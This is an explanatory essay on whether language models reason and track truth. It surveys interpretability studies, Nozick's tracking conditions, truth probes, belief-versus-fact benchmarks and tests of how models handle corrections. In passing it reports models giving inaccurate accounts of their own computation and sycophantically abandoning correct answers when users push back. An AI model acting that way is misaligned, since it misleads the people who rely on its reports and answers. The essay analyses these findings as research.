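In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found a less tidy mechanism in larger models trained on ordinary text. They traced sums to many separate components that each responded to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or a number with a certain last digit. Each component slightly raised the probability of the answers that fitted its pattern, and the right answer usually got the most support. Switching off the components for one pattern mainly harmed performance on sums that fitted that pattern. These components are local heuristics of the kind that could solve 38 + 45 from the answer's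 last digit and rough size.

The Anthropic team found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two paths. One estimated the size of the total, the other computed that 6 + 9 ends in 5, and together they produced 95. When the team asked the model how it got the answer, its output described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one and then add the tens. This did not match the computation the team had found.

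For two-digit numbers, the two paths together give the exact sum if the estimate is within 4 of it, because only one number that close to the estimate has the right last digit. For twenty-digit numbers, they would leave most of the middle digits undetermined. A model that adds longer numbers correctly must be doing something more, and the obvious candidate is writing out the columns. The same model may therefore use heuristics within a single pass and column addition in its written steps, so finding the heuristics doesn't show that the written steps play no part in producing the answer.

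### Words and the positions they fill

Logic depends on structure. "If P, then Q" and "if Q, then P" contain the same parts but have different consequences, so a reasoner must track which part is where. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that neural networks would have structured representations unless someone built them in. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, August 2026) reports evidence that networks learn structured representations from training.

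Suppose a network represented "cats" as (1, 2) and "dogs" as (3, 1), and represented a sentence by adding its words. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would then both add up to (4, 3) plus the numbers for "chase". To avoid this, the network has to tie each word, or filler, to its position, or role. One way is to give the roles numbers too, say (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object, and multiply every number in the filler by every number in its role. If we leave out the verb, this gives a small grid for each noun, and adding the two grids gives the following.

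| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats as subject, dogs as object | 1, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Dogs as subject, cats as object | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The two sentences now have different representations, and multiplying a grid by a role's numbers recovers the word in that role. Real networks would use hundreds or thousands of less convenient numbers, so nobody could see the structure by looking at them.

McCoy and colleagues' hypothesis is that a network's representation of a text is approximately

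*W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*,

where each *f* is a filler, each *r* is its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and *W* and *b* stretch and shift the result. The researchers decide what the fillers and roles are. A program then finds the numbers that bring the equation as close as possible to the network's own representations. Finally, they remove the network's representations, put in the equation's, and let the rest of the network run. If it still gives the right output, the equation has captured what the later stages need.

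They first tried this on small networks that copied, reversed or rearranged lists of letters. Roles that combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right kept average accuracy above 97 per cent in every case. Giving all the letters the same role, which throws away their order, worked badly. So did giving each letter a role based on its neighbours, even though this allows 729 roles, compared with 21 for the combined positions. Having many adjustable numbers is therefore not enough for the method to succeed.

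McCoy and colleagues next tested seven language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the words of a sentence or list from each model's representation of the full stop that followed, then gave the decoder the equation's version of that representation instead. With suitable roles, the decoder did about as well or better. This shows that all seven models store order in a form that the equation can describe, but not that they use it, because the decoder isn't part of the language model.

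They did test whether one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, uses what the equation captures. On six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar, they replaced the model's representations of the input at every layer with ones computed from the equation, and GPT-OSS itself produced the answer. Its accuracy fell most on arithmetic, by 2.36 percentage points.

The equation also predicts how to edit a representation. For example, given "the economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracting "polite" as an adjective on the object and adding it back as an adjective on the subject should make the model behave as if it had been given "the polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective this way worked 98 per cent of the time when GPT-OSS had to change a sentence's tense. The average across 31 types of edit to words or their roles was 90.3 per cent. In two of the grammar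 tasks, edits based only on word order, ignoring grammar, were also tested and mostly failed.

A model could still have a separate, unrelated code for every combination, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld some combinations (say, "scientist" as a subject) when they fitted the equation, then applied it to sentences that contained them. If the codes were unrelated, the equation would place the words in those combinations only by chance, which for three words means being right at most one time in six. It did much better than that for nearly all the models. GPT-OSS's arithmetic was an exception, so the evidence for a systematic code is weakest in arithmetic, where the other studies found heuristics.

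*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) gives the equation some further support. Zhang and McCoy derived probes and other standard tools for studying representations from it, and these worked about as well as the ordinary versions. The equation accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in the language models' representations, but a good deal remains that it doesn't describe.

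### From structure to inference

McCoy and colleagues conclude that neural networks approximate symbolic systems without exactly being them. This weakens the argument that language models can't reason because they lack structured representations. But it doesn't show that they reason, since a model could represent "all gamblers are painters" perfectly and then output whichever conclusion sounds most believable.

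GPT-OSS answered only 76 per cent of syllogisms correctly, even though its representations of the premises had the structure that the right answers require. The equation closely reproduced its performance on this task. McCoy and colleagues also point out that networks often handle new combinations badly. In an earlier study, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. A network may build structured representations only for the kinds of combination it has already seen.

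The edits come closer to testing inference, because the model has to calculate a new answer afterwards. When McCoy and colleagues changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 inside GPT-OSS, the answer should have changed from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8 per cent of the time. But such an edit is much like typing a different sum into the prompt. The right answer shows that later stages use the edited number, but they could be calculating −34 with either a rule or a set of heuristics.

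Editing an intermediate result would give stronger evidence, as replacing Texas with California did. Suppose a model is given the premises that all robins are birds, all birds have feathers and nothing with feathers is a fish, and is asked whether a robin can be a fish. If it reasons through the intermediate conclusion that robins have feathers, an experimenter should be able to find that conclusion inside the model and replace it with "robins have scales". The model should then stop concluding that robins aren't fish, because the premises don't rule out a fish with scales. If its answer stays the same, the model probably reached it some other way, perhaps by retrieving the memorized fact that robins aren't fish.

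## What it would be for a model to track truth

Tracking truth, unlike reasoning, requires a model's answers to change with the facts. That is not enough, because a clock that runs an hour fast changes with the time but is never right. A useful definition has to exclude such cases and distinguish tracking truth from what tests usually measure instead.

### Being right, calibrated and consistent

Suppose four programs report on the weather in a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days.

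| What the program says | Right | Calibrated | Consistent | Tracks the rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is certainly dry", every day | On 70% of days | No | Yes | No |
| "The chance of rain is 30 per cent", every day | Takes no side | Yes | Yes | No |
| "60 per cent" when a rain gauge is wet, "40 per cent" when it is dry | Every day, taking the likelier answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Answers "Is it raining?" from the gauge, but always says yes to "Is it dry?" | Always, on the first question | On the first question | No | On the first question |

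A forecaster is calibrated if claims that it gives a 30 per cent chance turn out true 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other figure. Where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a program that forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated without any information about that day's weather. A program that forecasts 60 per cent before rainy days and 40 per cent before dry ones is much less confident than it should be, but its forecasts depend on whether it will rain.

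A payment rule called the Brier score takes account of both. If a forecaster gives a claim probability *x*, the rule pays 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars when the claim is true and 1 − *x*² when it is false. Someone who is 70 per cent sure expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7 and only 70 cents from announcing certainty, so they do better by reporting their actual confidence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) mention the rule in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* as a standard way to find out how confident people are. Over many days, the calibrated program that ignores the weather averages 79 cents, while the badly calibrated one with the gauge averages 84.

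Evidence on how well language models are calibrated is mixed and rather old. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 finding that larger models are better calibrated. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which even leading models' confidence often failed to match their accuracy.

A model can also be right and inconsistent. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, asked a small Llama 3 model whether platypuses are mammals, and it correctly said yes. It also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. Taken strictly, those two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals. (People say "mammals don't lay eggs" as a generalisation with exceptions, so this is a mild case.)

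### Nozick's four conditions

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a stricter definition of tracking in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), as part of an account of knowledge. On his account, a person knows a claim if:

1. The claim is true.
2. The person believes it.
3. *Sensitivity*: if the claim were false, the person would not believe it.
4. *Adherence*: if the claim were true in slightly different circumstances, the person would still believe it.

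Requiring truth excludes the fast clock. Nozick uses a story about a dictator's assassination to show why adherence is also needed. The newspapers report the assassination, then falsely deny it, and everyone who sees the denials stops believing the report. One man misses the denials and still believes it. If the dictator had not been killed, there would have been no report and the man would not believe in the assassination, so his belief is sensitive. But he would have lost that belief if he had picked up a later paper, so we hesitate to say that he knows.

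The sensitivity and adherence conditions need one more restriction. A grandmother sees her visiting grandson and knows from looking at him that he is well. If he were ill, her family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe he was well. Nozick therefore applies both conditions only to situations in which the person uses the same method. If she looked at her grandson when he was ill, she would notice.

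Holding a language model's method fixed means fixing the prompt, the tools and whether the model can search the web. It also means deciding whether the method includes training. Suppose a model says that Paris is the capital of France. If the capital had always been Lyon, nearly all text about France would say so, and a model trained on that text would answer Lyon. But if the French government moved to Lyon tomorrow, the existing model would still answer Paris unless it had access to the news. So the answer is sensitive to the truth if the method includes training, but not if the method starts with the finished model. People who disagree about whether models track truth may disagree only because they have different methods in mind.

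### An objection, and safety

Ernest Sosa raised a well-known objection. You drop a bag of rubbish down the chute in your block of flats and believe that it will soon be in the basement. Your belief seems to be knowledge, but it isn't sensitive, because you would still hold it if the bag had snagged on the way down.

Sosa proposed replacing sensitivity with safety. A belief is safe if it is true in nearby situations where the person holds it. The belief about the rubbish is safe because bags rarely snag in a good chute. Unlike sensitivity, which depends on the nearest situation in which the claim is false, however far-fetched, safety depends only on situations close to the actual one. A tester should therefore vary facts that could easily have been different, and need not worry much about what a model would say about tomorrow's sunrise if the Earth had stopped turning.

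Safety has trouble with claims that could not have been false. If someone guesses that 7,919 is prime, the belief counts as safe because it is true in every situation, even though it is only a guess. Defenders of safety usually reply that the method must also not lead easily to false beliefs about similar claims. Sensitivity doesn't help either, because there is no situation in which 7,919 isn't prime. In mathematics, a tester therefore has to vary the claim instead of the facts, for instance by mixing primes with composite numbers that look prime.

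### What plays the part of belief

Nozick's conditions are about beliefs, and it isn't obvious what counts as a belief in a language model. The simplest candidate is what the model says, though few people would say a model believes the lines it writes for a villain or the things it says to please users.

Fierro and colleagues suggest that a model believes a claim if it assigns the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives. In their stricter version, the model must also believe everything that follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it. No person could meet this standard, since anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them. A looser version that covers only relevant consequences is more realistic.

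They also surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. When they asked whether current models know anything, 54 per cent of the philosophers said no and 11 per cent said yes. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 31 per cent saying no and 34 per cent yes. Some of this disagreement is about what "know" means. About half of the computer scientists accepted a definition of knowledge as true belief, while about half of the philosophers rejected it. The survey's five definitions did not include Nozick's tracking account, although the paper credits him with one of them, justified true belief.

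Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model. They propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about claims that the model ought to get right.
- *Coherence*: it treats a claim and its negation as opposites, gives rewordings the same status, and also covers combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
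- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading it works for every subject, from geography to arithmetic.
- *Use*: the model relies on it in working out what to say.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none of these criteria is enough alone. A representation of what most Westerners believe would look accurate on any list of settled facts. It could also look coherent, as could a representation of what is true in an imaginary world. An earlier team had trained probes to separate true statements from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

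Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' argument that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. They reply that a system's goal doesn't determine how it reaches the goal. Evolution selected people for reproducing, but we track the truth about many things because doing so helped us reproduce. Their reply shows that a model could track truth, though not that any model does. They also think behaviour is a poor guide to a model's beliefs because models don't make long-term plans or act in the world. This description of models was more accurate in 2024 than it is now that models run code and carry out long tasks.

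A behavioural test can avoid most of this dispute by measuring what the model affirms under fixed conditions. The test shows whether the model's assertions track the truth without settling whether they express beliefs.

### A test from paired situations

To test sensitivity and adherence, a tester needs pairs of situations that differ in whether a claim is true. Suppose the claim is that a library is open on Mondays. The tester sets up two copies of a simulated town that differ in the library's hours and in whatever those hours would normally affect, such as the sign on the door. The tester keeps the wording of the question, the tools and the length limit the same, and asks each question in a new session.

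When the test changes a fact and holds everything else fixed, the evidence for that fact has to change too. If the library's hours changed but the sign and every record stayed the same, nobody could notice, and failing the test would show only that no information had reached the model. The tester also has to reverse some questions, such as by asking whether the library is closed on Mondays instead of whether it is open, because a model that habitually says yes could otherwise seem to believe that it is open.

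Suppose a model answers questions about 100 claims, each in both situations.

| | Model affirms the claim | Model does not affirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim true | 95 | 5 |
| Claim false | 60 | 40 |

The model's adherence is 0.95 and its sensitivity is 0.40. (Nozick's conditions apply to one belief at a time, so these rates estimate how often the conditions hold.) The model would score 95 per cent on a test that used only the true versions, which would not reveal its low sensitivity. Most ordinary quizzes in which true claims predominate would not reveal it either. If 90 per cent of claims are true, this model gets 89.5 per cent right, slightly less than a program that affirms everything.

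The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the model's answer counts as evidence about a claim. When the model affirms a claim, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to only 61 per cent. Its refusals to affirm are more informative, because they are eight times as likely when the claim is false. A refusal lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 11 per cent.

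A more cautious model might have an adherence of 0.70 and a sensitivity of 0.97. It would score only 73 per cent on the quiz where 90 per cent of claims are true. But its affirmations would have a ratio of about 23, so they would raise the probability of a claim from 50 to 96 per cent. This model is therefore the better of the two for anyone who wants to rely on what a model affirms, even though it scores lower on the quiz. A model too cautious to affirm anything, however, would have perfect sensitivity and zero adherence, so a tester should always report both.

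On the same figures, a user might reasonably call the model's affirmations fairly safe even though the model is insensitive. When 90 per cent of claims are true, 93 per cent of the claims it affirms are true, because falsehoods are rare in that setting. If the same model checked invoices from a dishonest supplier, many more of its affirmations would be false.

The two rates also don't determine how many individual claims the model tracks. The model passed 40 of the false versions and failed five of the true ones, so it passed both versions of between 35 and 40 claims. The tester should count these pairs directly.

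### Ways to vary the facts

A simulated town gives the tester exact control over the facts, and the model can't know the answers from training. But the tester's text determines what is true in the town. If the prompt includes the library's timetable, a model can get full marks by copying it, which shows only that it can read the prompt. The test comes closer to measuring whether the model tracks truth if the model has to find out the facts for itself and some notices in the town are out of date, so that the text can differ from the facts.

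A tester can use facts that really changed after training instead of simulating a change. For example, the tester can ask the same system who holds an office before and after an election. A model without search can't have learned the result, so the best it can do is say that its information may be out of date. The test is therefore more useful for systems with search. It should include offices that did not change hands, because otherwise a system that always reports a change would do well. It should also check whether the system updates related facts. Fierro and colleagues describe work on editing models in which, if Lionel Messi moves to a new football team, the model should also change its answers about his league and where he lives. The drawback of using real changes is that the tester can't hold everything else constant, and an election changes much more than who holds the office.

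Common errors test another rival explanation, that models affirm whatever their training text says most often. For most facts, the text is right more often than wrong, so a model that tracks truth and one that tracks frequency give the same answers, and the likelihood ratio is about 1. Their answers differ when the text states a mistake more often than the truth. In an example from Cheang and colleagues, text about Barack Obama often mentions Chicago, which may lead a model to say that he was born there rather than in Honolulu. They say the same association leads to a correct answer when a model says he studied in Chicago, but he taught there and studied elsewhere, so the association can apparently mislead people too.

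A test that uses common errors varies the claims while the facts stay the same, so a tester should match each popular falsehood with an equally popular truth. Contamination is also a problem, because TruthfulQA, the best-known collection of popular misconceptions, has been public for years and a model may have been trained on the corrections.

### Inherited correction and live correction

The example of the French capital showed that a model's answer can depend on the facts through its training without depending on them now. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) bases its account of truth-tracking on this difference. Reynolds uses the term loosely to mean whatever makes a system's successes hold up in similar cases, not Nozick's conditions.

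Chemists repeat measurements, editors fix dates, and later writers tend to copy the corrected versions. A model trained on human writing benefits from some of these corrections, which is why it can be right about the boiling point of ethanol without ever measuring it. Training on propaganda doesn't make a model reliable in the same way, because people revise propaganda carefully but do so to persuade.

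Live correction requires that a new error can still reach the system and change its answer. Reynolds gives five requirements. Information about the fact has to reach the system, the system has to be able to detect a mismatch, and the check must not repeat the original mistake. The mismatch must also be specific enough to act on, and the system must be able to act on it in time. He describes a thermometer connected to a separate monitor that correctly warns when it drifts. If everyone ignores the warnings, the arrangement meets every requirement except the last and can't correct itself.

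In another useful example of his, a laboratory instrument and a bare model both output the sentence "This sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." The instrument would have given a different figure if the sample had contained a different amount of lead. The model may have given 3.2 mg just because that figure is typical of such reports, in which case the sample had no effect on its output, even if the figure is right.

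Training with a proof checker or software tests is an intermediate case. While training runs, the checker finds errors and the model is adjusted in response. Afterwards the model keeps what it learned but no longer has the checker. It may be much better at arithmetic, but it still can't check whether today's sales figure is right. Users can still correct a deployed model's errors, at least for the length of the session.

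If this account is right, each aid should help only with tasks that need the route it adds. These are some of Reynolds' predictions.

| Aid | Should help most with | Should help little with |
|---|---|---|
| Searching records | Recent facts, quotations and references | Questions that need a new measurement or experiment |
| Running code and reading the results | Calculations and programs that the results can correct | Errors that the chosen tool or test doesn't detect |
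| Image input | Recognising what is visible | Precise measurement |
| Sampling several answers and taking the commonest | Incoherent answers | Facts that none of the answers had access to |
| Training on people's ratings | Conversational manner | Facts that the raters couldn't check |

Reynolds proposes a medical experiment to test this. Half the questions would have answers in published guidelines, and the other half would depend on a particular patient's current measurements. Searching records should mainly help with the guideline questions, and a measuring tool with the patient questions. If search helped equally with both, that would count against his account. Another design is close to a paired test of sensitivity: a system would use either a frozen copy of a database or a live connection to it, and the experimenter would update the database in only some of the trials.

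These are proposals, and Reynolds reports no results from real systems. His simulations check only whether the planned analysis would work. The medical experiment is also a weak test of his specific theory, because anyone would expect guidelines to help with questions about guidelines. He acknowledges this, and wants to test whether his account predicts the results of new combinations of aids and tasks better than simpler accounts do. The distinction between inherited and live correction is useful even if it doesn't.

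### The search for an internal signal of truth

If a model had an internal signal for truth, reading it might reveal when the model was about to say something false. Many researchers have trained probes to find such a signal. They often report a probe's success as its AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true item a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

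In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) object that most probes must classify every statement as true or false, though a model may have no information either way. They trained a probe with a third class, "neither", on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The statements concerned the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The "neither" statements used made-up names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Probes with only two classes often confidently classified such statements as true or false, even after the researchers added a way for them to abstain. The three-class probe did much better, and it also worked better on subjects it was not trained on.

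They also found that the internal directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, and concluded that models don't store truth and falsehood as two ends of one scale. The design of the probes may partly explain this. One probe separated true statements from all the others, and another did the same for false statements. If the "true", "false" and "neither" groups sat at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the two probes' directions would be 120 degrees apart instead of 180, even though a straight line joins "true" to "false". The result is therefore better evidence that "neither" is separate than that truth and falsehood lie on different scales.

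It is less clear whether the "neither" signal represents missing knowledge. Every statement in that class contained a name the model had never seen, so the probe could have learned to detect unfamiliar names. The claim that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, which Herrmann and Levinstein mention, would be a good control because its words are familiar but nobody knows whether it is true.

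Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether models use the signal. They shifted a model's internal state along the "true" direction just before the end of a sentence, and compared the effect on the correct ending with that on a random one. The two effects differed by about 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for an older kind of probe. This is some evidence that models meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, though the effect is modest.

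Haller and colleagues tested whether the separation between true and false statements persists when their presentation changes. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, or translated the statements into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested new probes on the altered statements, so a failure couldn't be explained by a probe having been trained only on the original form. On simple statements in their original form, probes of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. In all four model families they tested, the separation got worse as the model assigned the text lower probability. Translation worsened it more than the drop in probability would predict.

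This counts against a robust signal, but some of the loss may come from the changes made to the statements. A typing error in a city's name can obscure which city the statement is about, and machine translation makes mistakes. Asking people to judge the altered statements would show how much of the meaning survived. Negation caused no loss in the one model for which Haller and colleagues report it, which suggests that earlier failures on negated sentences were partly due to the probes. That conflicts somewhat with Herrmann and Levinstein, whose probes failed even after some training on negations.

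Cheang and colleagues offer the most direct challenge. They asked two small models more than 12,000 factual questions, such as where a person was born. They then divided the wrong answers into two groups by stopping the model from using the name in the question and measuring how much its prediction changed. A large change meant the wrong answer came from something the model associated with the name, as it might associate Chicago with Obama. A small change meant the model was more or less guessing.

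| Llama 3 8B | Number of answers | AUC for telling them from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, from an association | 1,406 | 0.58–0.69 |
| Wrong, without one | 7,381 | 0.91–0.93 |

The probes easily detected guesses but did poorly on errors that came from an association. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal states mainly show whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Sorting the errors by how much they depended on the name made some similarity to right answers inevitable, as the researchers acknowledge for one of their measurements. But other parts of the process also looked alike, which the sorting did not guarantee. An AUC of 0.69 is still better than guessing, so there may also be a weak signal of truth.

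Errors from associations made up 14 per cent of answers about the most popular subjects and 1 per cent of answers about the least popular. An alarm based on these internal states would therefore work best on obscure questions, where users may already be suspicious, and worst on familiar ones.

Other truth probes could owe much of their success to detecting recall, since the models in these studies presumably recall more when a statement is about something in their training data. A better test would use true and false statements with equally strong associations. All these experiments used open models, most of them small. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, was the least robust in the main comparison by Haller and colleagues, but one model is little evidence of how larger ones would behave.

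### Telling belief from fact

Tracking truth also involves knowing which fact a question is about. If someone says, "I believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Do I believe that?", the answer is yes, even though the Wall isn't visible from there. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) tested 24 models on KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions of this and other kinds. When asked whether the user held a stated belief, GPT-4o was right 98.2 per cent of the time if the belief was true and 64.4 per cent if it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

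These failures don't show that the models had trouble with the facts, since Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs* reports that the newest models in the study were more than 90 per cent reliable at judging whether plain statements were true. An earlier version of the study, *Belief in the Machine* (2024), found that models scored 80.7 per cent on other people's false beliefs and 54.4 per cent on the user's own. A model that couldn't represent false beliefs at all should have failed on both.

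*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) argues that the models check whether a claim is true when they are asked whether the user believes it. Nguyen and Salim tested ten open models, including four from the Qwen 3.5 family, with 18 ways of expressing a belief. Models did 28 points better on true claims than on false ones when the user said "I believe", and 50 points better when the user said "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", they did 14 points better on false claims.

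Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3 to 80.7 per cent, averaged over four verbs such as "believe" and "think". Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2 per cent. In a sample of the models' chains of thought about false claims, 25.1 per cent of those that checked the claim led to the right answer, compared with 75.8 per cent of the rest. Because accuracy changed when the experimenters changed the instructions, there is good evidence that fact-checking causes many of the errors.

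However, the right answer to every question about the user's belief is yes, so a program that always says yes would score 100 per cent. Nguyen and Salim changed the order of the options, which rules out a preference for the first one, but not a tendency to say yes, which the instruction might strengthen. For future work, they suggest adding questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?", which would help to show whether the model has this tendency.

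In an invariance test, a model's answer about whether the user believes a claim should not depend on whether the claim is true, but these models' answers did. This failure matters to anyone who uses a model to take notes or record what a patient says. But it is poor evidence that models are indifferent to truth, since the mistake was to let the truth of the claim affect their answers. Nguyen and Salim did not test any closed models, so their results don't show whether the leading models of 2026 make the same mistake.

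## Keeping a correction through a session

A model that tracks truth should treat a user's correction differently depending on whether the correction is right. A model that admits a mistake and sticks to the new answer can seem to do this, but it has to meet four conditions before that is good evidence:

- *Acceptance*: it adopts a correction that is right.
- *Refusal*: it rejects a correction that is wrong.
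- *Persistence*: it keeps the new answer in later turns.
- *Carry-through*: it also changes whatever follows from the new answer.

Suppose a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. The user replies that the capital is Canberra, and the model agrees, so it passes on acceptance. If the user then wrongly claims that the capital of New Zealand is Auckland, and the model gives up its correct answer of Wellington, it fails on refusal. If the user asks for a table of capitals twenty turns later and the model puts Sydney next to Australia, it fails on persistence. If it puts Canberra in the table but adds that Australia's capital is on the coast, it fails on carry-through, because Canberra is inland.

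### Copying a correction and using it

Correcting a model in a chat doesn't change its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. The correction stays in the text of the session, which the model rereads each time it writes. A new session starts without it, unless the surrounding software has saved a note and adds it to the prompt. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), a study of how chatbots reproduce the language of perpetrators, assumes that correcting a model in one session can't affect another. Within a session, every model in the study accepted every criticism of its answers, including 54 out of 54 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but a model that agreed with any criticism at all would get the same score.

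A model that repeats a correction may only be copying it, because the correction is still in the text. Using the correction in a new inference is stronger evidence. Suppose a model has worked out that a half-hour meeting starting at 10:50 ends at 11:20, and the user then says the meeting lasts 45 minutes. The model can copy "45 minutes" from the conversation, but it has to calculate the new finishing time of 11:35. If it still gives 11:20, it has probably copied its old answer. Invented details like these make a better test than the Canberra example, because a model could have learned in training that Canberra is inland.

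Models can also restate a change correctly without following it. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to list which of a user's formatting rules were in force and which the user had withdrawn. In conversations like those used for training, the list was exactly right on 92 per cent of turns. But the model's answers followed about 26 per cent of the withdrawn rules, compared with 11 per cent before training. Further training on pairs of answers, one that followed a withdrawn rule and one that didn't, reduced this to 4 per cent. Formatting rules aren't true or false, but the result is a good reason not to treat an accurate summary of a correction as proof that the model is using it.

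### Separating discernment from compliance

A tester can measure acceptance and refusal by how often the model adopts right corrections and how often it adopts wrong ones. These rates resemble those used earlier for adherence and sensitivity, except that here the user's claim varies while the facts stay the same. The tester can combine the two rates into a single score, d′ ("d-prime"), which psychologists use to measure how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart.

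*Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, describes the calculation. The calculation converts each rate to a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left. The z-score is 0 for 50 per cent, 1.28 for 90 per cent and −0.84 for 20 per cent. Subtracting the z-score for wrong corrections from the one for right corrections gives d′. The models in this table are invented.

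| | Right corrections adopted | Wrong corrections adopted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning model | 90% | 20% | 2.1 |
| Compliant model | 90% | 85% | 0.2 |
| Stubborn model | 20% | 1% | 1.5 |

Suppose the model assigns each correction a level of plausibility and adopts any correction above some threshold. Right corrections get higher levels on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The score d′ measures the distance between the two averages relative to the spread within each group. Lowering the threshold makes the model adopt more corrections of both kinds but doesn't change d′. The stubborn model therefore has a much better score than the compliant one, even though it rejects most right corrections. Users still need to know how often a model adopts each kind, since one that rejects 80 per cent of right corrections is frustrating to work with.

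A rate of 100 per cent has an infinite z-score. A standard fix is to add 0.5 to the number of corrections adopted and 1 to the number offered, so 20 out of 20 becomes 97.6 per cent.

A tester should also check that d′ stays the same when the threshold moves. *Represented but misread* (2026), which asked models to recognise AI-written text, changed the order of the answer options and told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. Both changes should move the threshold without changing d′. For corrections, a tester could tell the model that the user is usually right, or usually wrong.

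The choice of questions can distort the score too. A correction can be right only if the model has made a mistake, and models make more mistakes on difficult questions. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones to suit the user, and suggests that they were less confident in the wrong answers. A model that gives way whenever it is unsure will adopt many right corrections and few wrong ones without assessing any of them. The relation between its confidence and the truth is some evidence that it tracks truth, but it would adopt a wrong correction to a difficult question just as readily as a right one. To check for this, the tester should offer both right and wrong corrections to the same mistaken answers.

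### Five models and three challenges

Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, challenged five models on 2,511 maths word problems. After each answer, they tried three challenges, each in a separate continuation of the conversation. They asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure its particular answer was correct, and suggested a different answer, as in "Shouldn't it be 36?" The ranges cover all three challenges.

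| | Right answers kept | Wrong answers put right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | at most 62.1% |

GPT-4o tended to keep its right answers, but it also kept between 71.6 and 73.1 per cent of its wrong ones, so much of its stability is reluctance to change rather than good judgement. Claude seems more discerning, since it kept nearly all its right answers and only 57 to 59 per cent of its wrong ones. But it got only about 50 problems wrong, so its figures for wrong answers are very rough.

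The DeepSeek model, a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, corrected most of its wrong answers. But 95 per cent of its original answers were right, so each challenge led it to fix roughly 80 or 90 wrong answers and abandon between about 740 and 1,040 right ones. These rates imply that its accuracy fell to about 62 per cent on average, while the study's appendix gives 37 per cent. At least one figure must be wrong or counted differently, but either way the challenges made this model much less accurate.

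Giving up a right answer when asked "Are you sure?" is sycophancy, which means changing an answer to agree with a user who has given no reason. Claude rarely did this on ordinary problems. But another 2,600 problems left out necessary information, so the right response was to say that they had no definite answer. When the user suggested 36, Claude gave that answer 1,127 times, while GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt it. Claude's ability to reject a wrong suggestion therefore seems to depend heavily on having a definite answer of its own.

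Lachenmaier and colleagues chose 36 because it was not the answer to any of the problems, so none of their challenges offered a right correction. The experiment measures whether models refuse wrong corrections and whether they find their own mistakes when challenged, but it can't measure whether they accept right corrections, and it can't give a d′. None of the five models is among the newest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, came out in 2025.

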